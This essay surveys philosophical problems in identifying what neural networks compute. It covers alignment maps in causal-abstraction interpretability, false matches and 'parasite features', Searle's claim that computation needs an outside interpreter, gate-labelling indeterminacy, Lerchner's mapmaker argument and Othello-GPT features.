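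For the other algorithms, nonlinear maps usually scored close to 100 per cent on test inputs. Training these maps on language models took some care. In one run, the loss barely moved between steps 4,000 and 6,000 and then dropped suddenly. The smaller models needed higher numerical precision, and no map worked well for one of five separately trained versions of the 410-million-parameter model. Despite these difficulties, an analyst with a powerful map and an ordinary amount of data can evidently find false matches.

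### The dilemma, and trouble with linear maps

Analysts who allow only linear maps may miss variables that a network stores in another form, but if they allow any map, they can find variables that the network doesn't have. Sutter, Minder and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma. Probes had a similar problem earlier, because an unlimited probe could decode any grammatical property from BERT.

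Some evidence points to structure that linear maps would miss. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe small recurrent networks that learned to repeat sequences of symbols. The direction of a vector identified the symbol and its size identified the position, so a single line could hold the same symbol at two positions. Geiger, Harding and Icard knew of no variable stored nonlinearly in a pretrained large language model. This may be partly because most researchers have looked for variables with linear methods.

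In *Parasite Features* (November 2026), Sutter, Yao and colleagues weaken the case for linear maps by showing that even these can connect two unrelated parts of a network. They imagine a language model with an extra unit that is −1 if a sentence's subject is a man and 1 if it is a woman. No later layer uses this unit. The model also has a direction that controls whether the next verb is singular or plural.

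Suppose the coordinate along that direction, $n$, is −1 for singular and 1 for plural, and call the idle unit $g$. For "the man next to the counter", both $n$ and $g$ are −1. An analyst can use a reversible linear map to describe the activation by $g$ and $n - g$ instead. If the analyst replaces $g$ with its value from a sentence about a woman, which is 1, and keeps $n - g$ at 0, then $n$ becomes 1. The model then gives "are" a higher probability than "is", as if the subject's gender determined the verb's number.

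This resembles the dormant pathway that Makelov and colleagues found, but here the direction that changes the output can be one the model normally uses. Sutter, Yao and colleagues prove that a linear map can make such a connection whenever one direction separates the inputs cleanly enough and another controls the output. They prove a similar result for rotations under stricter conditions. In the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, a rotation followed by a linear adjustment of two coordinates made gender control the verb's number.

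Nobody would seriously propose that algorithm, but their second example had appeared in an interpretability benchmark as a plausible account of how a model adds two-digit numbers. In this account, the model stores whether to carry a one. Llama-3.1-8B answers 91 for 27 + 64. If the account is right, replacing its stored "carry" with the "no carry" from 18 + 11 should change the answer to 81.

Rotations alone failed to find this variable, but a rotation combined with an adjustment to two coordinates found it. Sutter, Yao and colleagues then moved activations within the plane formed by those two coordinates. One direction separated sums with a carry from sums without one, and moving along a perpendicular direction changed the answer by ten. For ordinary subject-verb agreement, where the model should use the variable, the direction that separates the cases and the direction that controls the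 output could line up.

Deleting both coordinates lowered accuracy on addition from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent, while deleting random planes left it at about 99.1. So the model can add without those coordinates, although other components may have compensated. The researchers could also make the supposed carry variable change the answer by amounts other than ten, which is hard to reconcile with it being a carry.

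### Limiting the map or looking to content

A principled limit on the map's complexity would resolve the dilemma. Researchers never agreed on such a limit for probes, and Sutter, Minder and colleagues expect the same difficulty here. They prefer linear maps because their scores follow the language model's learning, but admit that they can't formally justify this preference. They advise using linear maps where there is reason to think a feature is linear, and otherwise weighing accuracy against complexity case by case.

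Some researchers impose narrower limits. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026), for example, uses linear maps that cannot lengthen a vector, but notes that two models can still have more than one alignment. The results on parasite features also suggest that no simple limit of this kind will be enough by itself.

Another approach starts from what a network's states represent. If a theory of content could determine this independently, analysts could allow only interventions that change one meaningful state into another. That would exclude the arbitrary serial numbers in the proof. On many theories, however, a state's content depends at least partly on its causal role. An analyst has to divide the network into variables before identifying their roles, and each alignment map divides it differently. A theory of content can therefore provide an independent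 answer only if it relies on something more than causal role, such as the function that selection or training gave the state.

### Predicting behaviour on new inputs

Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the theorem's conclusion that a network implements every algorithm it can be matched to. They think this minimal notion of implementation is useful, because even a strange map gives an analyst reliable control over the network's behaviour. But they deny that every implementation explains that behaviour, because a good explanation should also predict what the system will do in untested cases.

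Suppose a child can do the two-pair task with shapes and faces, and we explain this by saying that the child uses the three-gate circuit. We should then expect them to succeed with pairs of arrows pointing up or down, provided they can tell the arrows apart. If they fail, the circuit at best describes what they do with shapes and faces. We couldn't predict how the child would do with arrows from a lookup table that covers only the tested inputs.

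An experiment by Sutter, Minder and colleagues supports this proposal. In their main test on language models, the test sentences were new but could contain names from the sentences used to train the maps. When they tested with only new names, no map worked on the randomly initialised 410-million-parameter model. On the trained model, a nonlinear map still scored 100 per cent and a linear map scored fairly high. The test can therefore distinguish a trained network from an untrained one using equally powerful maps, but only if the test inputs differ enough from those used to train the maps.

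Geiger, Harding and Icard also cite 2025 work by Huang and colleagues, which used only linear maps. For example, a model might have to determine whether a price lies between two numbers, with the price in Canadian dollars in one version of the task and Turkish lira in another. Finding the model's causal variables helped predict whether it would answer correctly on unfamiliar versions, including some where other prediction methods could fail. Roughly, the model succeeded when it applied the same algorithm to the new input.

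This is better evidence for linear maps than for nonlinear ones. The trained model in the names experiment may represent names in an orderly way, and a powerful map could use that order to compute who gave something to whom. The map would then work on new names even though the model never used that variable. Sutter, Minder and colleagues also did not use new names to compare rival algorithms for the same model.

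Rival algorithms can be a problem even without powerful maps. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux and colleagues matched an exclusive-or network to several incompatible algorithms. New inputs can help an analyst choose between algorithms that predict different behaviour on them. But exclusive-or has only four possible inputs, and every correct algorithm gives the same answers to all of them.

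## Whether computation needs an outside interpreter

Searle held that computation requires symbols, and that a physical state is a symbol only if someone treats it as one. He would therefore deny that a neural network computes by its own nature, even if researchers agreed on a limit for alignment maps that left exactly one algorithm for each network. This objection doesn't depend on his example of a wall that supposedly runs WordStar, and he considered it the deeper problem.

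### From symbols to observers

The argument has four steps:

1. Computation is the manipulation of symbols, such as 0s and 1s, according to rules.
2. Being a symbol is not a physical property.
3. Physical states are therefore symbols only because someone gives them that role.
4. So nobody can discover that a brain, or anything else, is a computer by its own nature. People can only assign a computation to it.

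The first step comes from the mathematician Alan Turing, whose imaginary machine reads and rewrites 0s and 1s on a tape. The second rests on the fact that a real computer contains voltages, not 0s and 1s. Engineers decide by convention which voltage counts as a 1, and a computer doesn't even need electricity. The philosopher Ned Block describes a gate that works with cats, mice and cheese. Each 1 in these machines is a physical thing, but the 1s have no physical feature in common.

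Searle thinks the question whether the brain is a computer has no clear sense, like the question whether it is a book, so he doesn't conclude that the brain isn't a computer. He allows that scientists might find a pattern of events in a brain that matches the steps of vi, a text editor, but he holds that the pattern would be a computation only if someone interpreted it as one. Similarly, we might find a natural object shaped like a chair, but it wouldn't function as a chair until someone used it or regarded it as one.

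In his better-known argument, the Chinese Room, a person who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following a program's instructions for handling the characters. The person runs the program without understanding a word, so running a program isn't enough for understanding. When he made that argument in 1980, he assumed that the program's symbols were really there, but he withdrew this assumption in 1990. Preston explains in *From Observer-Relativity to Assignment-Dependence* that the Chinese Room is meant to prove that computation isn't sufficient for a mind, while the newer argument is meant to prove that it can't be necessary either.

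Defenders of the computer model often compare computers to thermostats or carburettors, which can also be made from different materials. Searle replies that we define a carburettor by its physical effects, so nobody proposes to build one from pigeons, although some have said trained pigeons could form a computer. Hearts pump blood and leaves photosynthesise whatever anyone thinks, and he sees no such fact that would make a brain a computer.

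A computer made of pigeons must produce physical effects, just as a carburettor must, because each bird has to peck at the right moment in response to the others. The difference is that we can state the effects a computer requires without naming any material or force.

### Three senses of "intrinsic"

Endicott (1996), in *Searle, Syntax, and Observer Relativity*, finds three meanings of "intrinsic" in the claim that symbols are not intrinsic to physics. A property might count as intrinsic because:

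- the physical facts determine whether something has it;
- we can define it in physical terms;
- it is real, and not something that we merely talk about as if it were there.

The examples of the cats and the voltages show at most that we can't define a symbol in physical terms. It doesn't follow that symbols aren't real, which Searle needs in order to conclude that a brain isn't really a computer. We can't define a pump in physical terms either, since a heart and a bicycle pump have little in common physically, but hearts really do pump. Preston makes the same objection using biological functions, which belong to the organs that have them even though physics doesn't define them.

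The most serious version of the argument holds that the physical facts don't determine what a system computes, and this may still be true. Preston thinks the argument contains some truth but that "observer-relative" is the wrong name for it. Whether a laptop computes depends on its designers having assigned 0 and 1 to two kinds of electronic state, not on whether anyone is watching it or what anyone now thinks of it. Preston calls this assignment-dependence and compares it to money. A piece of paper is currency because a central bank gave it that status, but once the bank has done so, anyone who denies that it is currency is wrong.

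Endicott objected that some ways of treating a thing are correct, so treating states as symbols doesn't make the symbols unreal. Preston replies that no assignment of 0 and 1 to voltages is more correct than its opposite, because a designer could equally well have let the low voltage be 1. But the choice is arbitrary only within limits, and Searle himself later accepted that people can't use just any piece of circuitry as a particular gate.

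On this weaker view, computers literally compute, but that isn't a fact of natural science. Describing a brain as computing would extend a concept that people first applied to human clerks and then to machines, and Preston allows that scientists might have good reasons to extend it. This is a much weaker claim than that the description has no clear sense. Endicott concludes that someone who thinks the mind really has computational states needn't be troubled, because the key premises need more support.

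### Who reads the symbols

If there are symbols in the brain, it seems that someone has to read them. Searle thinks that computational theories of mind nearly always commit the homunculus fallacy by assuming such a reader without admitting it. David Marr's theory of vision, for instance, explains how the visual system turns the flat image on the retina into a description of a three-dimensional scene, which leaves the question of who reads the description. An ordinary computer doesn't raise this problem, because its user reads the symbols.

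Daniel Dennett suggested in 1978 that we can replace a clever inner reader, or homunculus, with a team of more stupid ones, and each of these with a team of still more stupid ones, until the work is so simple that a switch can do it. Searle illustrates this with a computer that multiplies 6 by 8. The first homunculus can multiply. We can replace it with one that can only add, which gets 48 by adding 6 to itself seven times. We can replace that one with others that can only convert numbers to binary, and those with others that can only write a 0 or erase a 1.

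Searle answers that the last step still needs a reader, because he thinks only an outside interpreter can make the switch's two positions a 0 and a 1. He adds that his opponents already admit that the multiplication depends on an observer, so they can't claim that the 0s and 1s are really there. Endicott says that this misdescribes Searle's opponents. Most believe that the higher levels are as real as the lower ones they depend on, and John Haugeland, whom Searle cites, wrote that a higher level may be the only one that matters.

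Dennett's method explains how a machine can multiply although no part of it understands multiplication. It doesn't explain what makes a switch's position a 1, so Searle is right that it answers a different question. But we can explain how the computer arrives at its display without calling anything a 1. Each switch moves because of the positions of other switches, and the last switches light up certain parts of the screen. The user's only role is to recognise the lit-up shape as the number 48.

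Searle also says that asking how the visual system computes an object's distance is like asking how a nail computes how far to go into a board. The nail's depth depends on the blow and the density of the wood, but no part of the nail carries a separate value for density that an experimenter could change without changing the wood. A visual system might well have a part that carries a value for the size of the image on the retina, and an experimenter could find it by intervening.

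### What a program explains

According to Searle, symbols and programs have no causal powers of their own. A voltage makes the next transistor switch, and calling the voltage a 1 adds nothing to its effect. He admits that this leaves a puzzle, because people who work with computers routinely cite programs as causes. They say, for example, that a key had a certain effect because the machine was running the text editor vi rather than Emacs.

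His solution is that these explanations refer indirectly to the intentions of the people who wrote or installed the program. In the same way, we can say that a book opens with a remark about happy families because it is *Anna Karenina*. When a person does long division by consciously following rules, the rules explain the result. He argues that a brain has neither an outside programmer nor anyone who consciously follows the rules of the supposed program, so the program explains nothing.

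Endicott points out that this argument depends on the earlier steps. Searle denies that 0s and 1s have causal powers because he thinks they exist only in an observer's interpretation, so anyone who rejects the earlier steps can reject this one too.

An interventionist view of causation also gives a direct reply to the claim that computation needs an outside interpreter. On this view, one thing is a cause of another if changing the first by an intervention would change the second. Replacing vi with Emacs on the same machine changes what a given key does, but running vi on a machine with quite different chips does not. So it makes a difference which program is running, while many details of the hardware make none. The programmer's intentions can't account for this, because a bug in the program can explain a crash that nobody intended.

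A program has no effects beyond those of the circuits that run it, just as a beating heart has no effects beyond those of its cells and the blood they push. If this meant that programs cause nothing, it would also mean that pumping causes nothing, yet Searle counts pumping as a real and discoverable fact about hearts.

Two of Searle's other examples are also less damaging than he supposes. He observes that a word processor simulates a typewriter very well, yet nobody concludes that typewriters run word-processing software. Interventions show why that conclusion would be wrong. Changing a letter in a word processor's memory changes the page it prints later, but a mechanical typewriter has no corresponding part, so the two match only in what they put on paper. Searle also notes that a famous study of frogs' vision used only anatomy and physiology and never mentioned a program. However, the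 passage he quotes from it describes nerve fibres that respond to the edge of an object whatever the edge's shape, and whether the object is lighter or darker than its background. That description already leaves out most of the physiology and identifies which differences affect the fibre's response.

Endicott reports a referee's further distinction between having the capacity to implement a program and actually implementing it. Many systems may go through states that match a program's steps, and so have the capacity to implement it, but a system actually implements the program only if a stored copy of it interacts causally with the rest of the device. This criterion fits a laptop running vi, but it's too narrow for brains and neural networks, where nobody has found a stored program separate from the machinery that runs it.

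### Computing as a mechanism's function

Gualtiero Piccinini, Marcin Miłkowski and others have developed a mechanistic account of computation, on which computing is much more like pumping than Searle allows. As Bishop and Nasuto (2026) describe the account in *From Maps to Metabolism*, computation is a genuine property of certain physical mechanisms, which have it because of how their parts are organised and what those parts do. Papayannopoulos, Fresco and Shagrir add in *On Two Different Kinds of Computational Indeterminacy* that many versions also require the computation to make a stable contribution to the system's goal, which may come from evolution, learning or design.

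On this account, the first step of Searle's argument is false. A mechanism can compute by responding differently to some of its physical states than to others, and the states don't have to be symbols of anything. A rock doesn't compute, because none of its parts has the function of responding to differences between the states of other parts.

Bishop and Nasuto don't think this removes the need for an observer. To describe a mechanism as computing, someone has to decide where it begins and ends, what counts as an input and an output, and which physical states to treat as the same. They accept that evolution narrows the options, but in their view, natural selection for useful mechanisms doesn't determine a single computational description of them. Even a description that fits a mechanism closely is still an observer's representation of it.

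Part of this objection applies to any mechanism, because someone has to decide where it begins and ends. An anatomist has to decide where the heart ends and the arteries begin, but whether the heart pumps blood doesn't depend on that decision. The objection is more serious if one mechanism fits several computations that contradict each other even after its boundaries are settled.

### One gate, two functions

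The standard example is a gate with two inputs and one output. In the version in *The indeterminacy of computation* (Fresco, Copeland and Wolf, 2021), each input and output carries either a low voltage (0.2 to 0.7 volts) or a high one (1.0 to 1.5 volts), and the output is high only when both inputs are high.

| Input 1 | Input 2 | Output | If high counts as 1 | If high counts as 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
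| Low | Low | Low | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| Low | High | Low | 0, 1 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| High | Low | Low | 1, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| High | High | High | 1, 1 → 1 | 0, 0 → 0 |

If high counts as 1, the gate computes AND, which gives 1 only when both inputs are 1. If high counts as 0, the same gate computes OR, which gives 1 when at least one input is 1. Nothing inside the gate favours either reading, and Fresco and colleagues conclude that there is no fact about which of the two it computes.

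The observer has far less freedom here than with the wall. An engineer can measure which voltages lead to which, and Fresco and colleagues treat any statement about this as a scientific hypothesis that may be wrong. No one can therefore choose what goes in the first three columns of the table, and the observer chooses only between the last two.

Even this choice makes no difference for some functions. A NOT gate turns each value into the other, so it computes NOT whichever voltage counts as 1. Swapping the labels changes 12 of the 16 possible functions from two binary inputs to one binary output and leaves the other 4 the same.

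An ambiguity in what the parts compute can also disappear in the whole circuit. Computers add numbers with a circuit called a full adder, which counts how many of its three inputs are 1 and gives the total as a two-digit binary number. If two inputs are high and one is low, then with high as 1 the total is 2, or 10 in binary, so the outputs are high and low. With high as 0, only one input is a 1, and the same outputs read 01, which is again the right total. This works for every input, because swapping the labels changes both the number of 1s in the inputs and the total in the outputs from $k$ to $3-k$. The circuit is therefore an adder under either labelling, even if it contains AND gates that become OR gates, and OR gates that become AND gates, when the labels are swapped. Bishop and Nasuto concede that fewer readings fit a system as it becomes more complex, but maintain that what it computes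 still depends on which voltage counts as 1, which is not true of the full adder.

Where the two readings give different functions, connecting the gate to something makes them easier to understand. Suppose turning either of two keys makes its input high, and a high output unlocks a safe. On the AND reading, 1 stands for a turned key and an open lock, so the safe unlocks if both keys are turned. On the OR reading, 1 stands for an unturned key and a closed lock, so the safe stays locked if at least one key is unturned. Both readings describe the same behaviour, so people who prefer different ones aren't disagreeing about how the gate works.

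Labels can also turn one kind of arithmetic into another. A slide rule physically adds lengths, so lengths of 2 and 3 make 5. Papayannopoulos and colleagues point out that if we label each length $x$ with the number $2^x$, the same movement multiplies 4 by 8 to get 32. Slide rule designers deliberately used this fact by marking the rule with a logarithmic scale.

### Grouping the states

Shagrir's *On Egan's Conception of Computation* distinguishes choosing labels from choosing which physical states to group together. The gate had two clearly separate voltage ranges, so there seemed to be no choice about how to group its states. Papayannopoulos and colleagues describe a device with three ranges: low (0 to 3 volts), middle (4 to 6) and high (7 to 10). Its output is high if exactly one input is high, low if both inputs are low, and middle in every other case. An analyst who wants to describe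 the device with only two values can group the ranges in three ways.

| Grouping | Rule that results |
|---|---|
| Low with middle, high alone | The output is high if exactly one input is high |
| Middle with high, low alone | The output is low only if both inputs are low |
| Low with high, middle alone | None |

The last grouping fails because two low inputs give a low output and two high inputs give a middle one. It puts low and high inputs in the same group but these two outputs in different groups, so no rule can determine the output's group from the inputs' groups.

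The two groupings that succeed give different causal structures. One corresponds to exclusive-or and the other to OR or AND, depending on the labels. Both rules are true of the device on every input and under every intervention on its inputs, and they don't contradict each other, so their difference doesn't make the causal structure depend on the observer. An analyst chooses which rule to describe, but the third grouping fails regardless of that choice.

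Philosophers draw different conclusions from such cases. Papayannopoulos and colleagues report that Chalmers accepts that one system can perform several computations at once and doesn't find this alarming. Piccinini thinks the system's interaction with its surroundings determines which one counts. Shagrir holds that the device implements all the structures but typically computes only one function, which depends on what its states represent. Dewhurst, in *Individuation Without Representation*, resists appealing to representation and would identify a computation by physical properties such as voltages. Fresco and colleagues object that an electrical AND gate and a hydraulic one would then compute different functions.

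Frances Egan's answer, in *Author's Reply to Oron Shagrir*, is close to the interventionist one. How a gate reacts to each input is a fact about its causal organisation. People may add an account of what the voltages represent, but that doesn't explain the gate's behaviour. This seems right about the gate, but to learn what a brain region contributes to an animal's behaviour, scientists also need to know where its inputs come from and what its outputs affect. Fresco and colleagues therefore recommend studying neighbouring structures to settle on one function, instead of stopping at the answer "AND or OR".

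### The mapmaker

In March 2026, Alexander Lerchner revived the argument in a version that says computation requires experience. Lerchner works at Google DeepMind, but PPC Land's *Google DeepMind researcher argues AI can never be conscious* (2026) reports that the findings are not the company's position. *The Abstraction Fallacy* (Lerchner, 2026) distinguishes two processes that people often conflate. In *discretisation*, a physical system settles into a stable state, as when a transistor holds at 5 volts. This requires no observer. In *alphabetisation*, someone treats a range of physical states as one symbol from a finite set. Because physical quantities vary continuously, Lerchner argues that physics can produce stable states but cannot supply the set of symbols.

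Lerchner argues that the alphabet has to come from a "mapmaker", an agent that forms concepts from its own experience and attaches physical tokens to them. To avoid the homunculus fallacy, he identifies the mapmaker with the whole living organism rather than a little reader in its head. On this view, computation presupposes an experiencing agent, so it can't produce experience. Lerchner concludes that no program could make a machine conscious, although a machine with the right physical constitution might be.

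Lerchner argues that the mechanistic account doesn't avoid the problem, because a mechanism has stable states but someone else has to group them into digits. His example is a device that steps through a fixed series of voltages. Depending on the key used to read it, the series is a melody, the same melody backwards, or a stream of share prices. But the device passes from each voltage to the next in the same way whichever key is used. Like the gate's labels, the keys assign different meanings to the same causal structure.

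Lerchner's claim about grouping would be more damaging if it were true. A rise from 2.0 to 2.1 volts is a real physical event, but it makes no difference to the computation. Lerchner says this is because the mapmaker has decided to count both voltages as the same symbol, but in a working circuit the next gate doesn't distinguish them either. For example, raising an input of Fresco and colleagues' gate from 1.1 to 1.4 volts leaves its output in the same range. Engineers chose the components to produce this behavior, but the gate would still respond to both voltages alike if everyone forgot what they stood for. The grouping is then a fact about the circuit, and the mapmaker supplies only the names 0 and 1.

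Critics have focused on the role of experience. Alex Bogdan objects that Lerchner treats having a concept as already requiring consciousness, which risks settling the question by definition. A machine might be able to group physical states as an agent does, but Lerchner denies this on the grounds that a machine's groupings aren't real concepts, because no experience lies behind them.

Bishop and Nasuto, the argument's most thorough defenders, trace its parts back through Searle to earlier writers. When a critic, Seraphina, calls it circular, they answer that the people reasoning in a circle are those who infer consciousness from computation. Even if that is so, Lerchner's reasoning could still be circular too. Their better defence is that however much we learn about a mechanism, we still have some choice in how to describe it. In their example, someone connects a chess program to a strip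 of coloured lights in an art installation. The program then serves a different purpose, and they infer that there is no fact about what it is doing apart from human practices. That may be true of its purpose, but changing a stored value has the same effect on the later stored values whether these end up moving a chess piece or turning on a light.

### What an interpreter adds to a tested feature

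Othello-GPT's directions for "mine" and "yours" are some of the best-tested features in interpretability. When Nanda and colleagues used them to edit the network's internal representation of the board, its top-ranked moves changed to match the edited board.

The causal part of this result does not depend on an interpreter. Changing the activation changes which moves the network ranks highest, and would do so even if nobody had ever played Othello. Searle could accept this, since he allows that people can discover patterns in nature, but he would add that the pattern is a computation only because we interpret it as one. An analyst could agree with him and still predict the network's next move just as well.

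Lerchner would object that even the activations are a mapmaker's work, because each number in them is a string of binary digits on a chip. Engineers did decide which voltages count as 1, and this is a clear case of what Preston calls assignment. If they had decided otherwise, we would write different numbers for the same activation, but the same physical change in the chip's memory would still lead to the same change on the screen.

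The division between "mine" and "yours" is a grouping, so an analyst can test it by shifting an activation gradually along the direction and watching the ranking of moves. If the ranking stays the same over a wide range and then switches, the network's later layers are doing the grouping, as the next gate does in a circuit. If the ranking changes a little with every step, the boundary comes from the analyst's description.

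An analyst has less freedom to swap the labels "mine" and "yours" than to swap the gate's 0 and 1. If "mine" and "yours" were swapped, the rules of Othello would predict the opponent's legal moves, which are generally not the moves the network ranks highest. Once we know which square each move refers to, we can use the experiments to determine which label belongs where.

But we can't tell from the experiments which square each move refers to. The network receives only tokens, one of which we take to stand for the square c4. Suppose we rotate the board by 180 degrees, so that this token stands for f5 and every other token stands for the square opposite its old one. The opening position looks the same after the rotation, and the rules are the same in every direction, so every legal game is still legal. The network plays Othello exactly as well as before, with the same weights and activations,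 and the feature that tracked the disc on c4 now tracks the disc on f5. No intervention on the network could favour one reading over the other. The researchers' code fixed the reading by assigning a token to each square.
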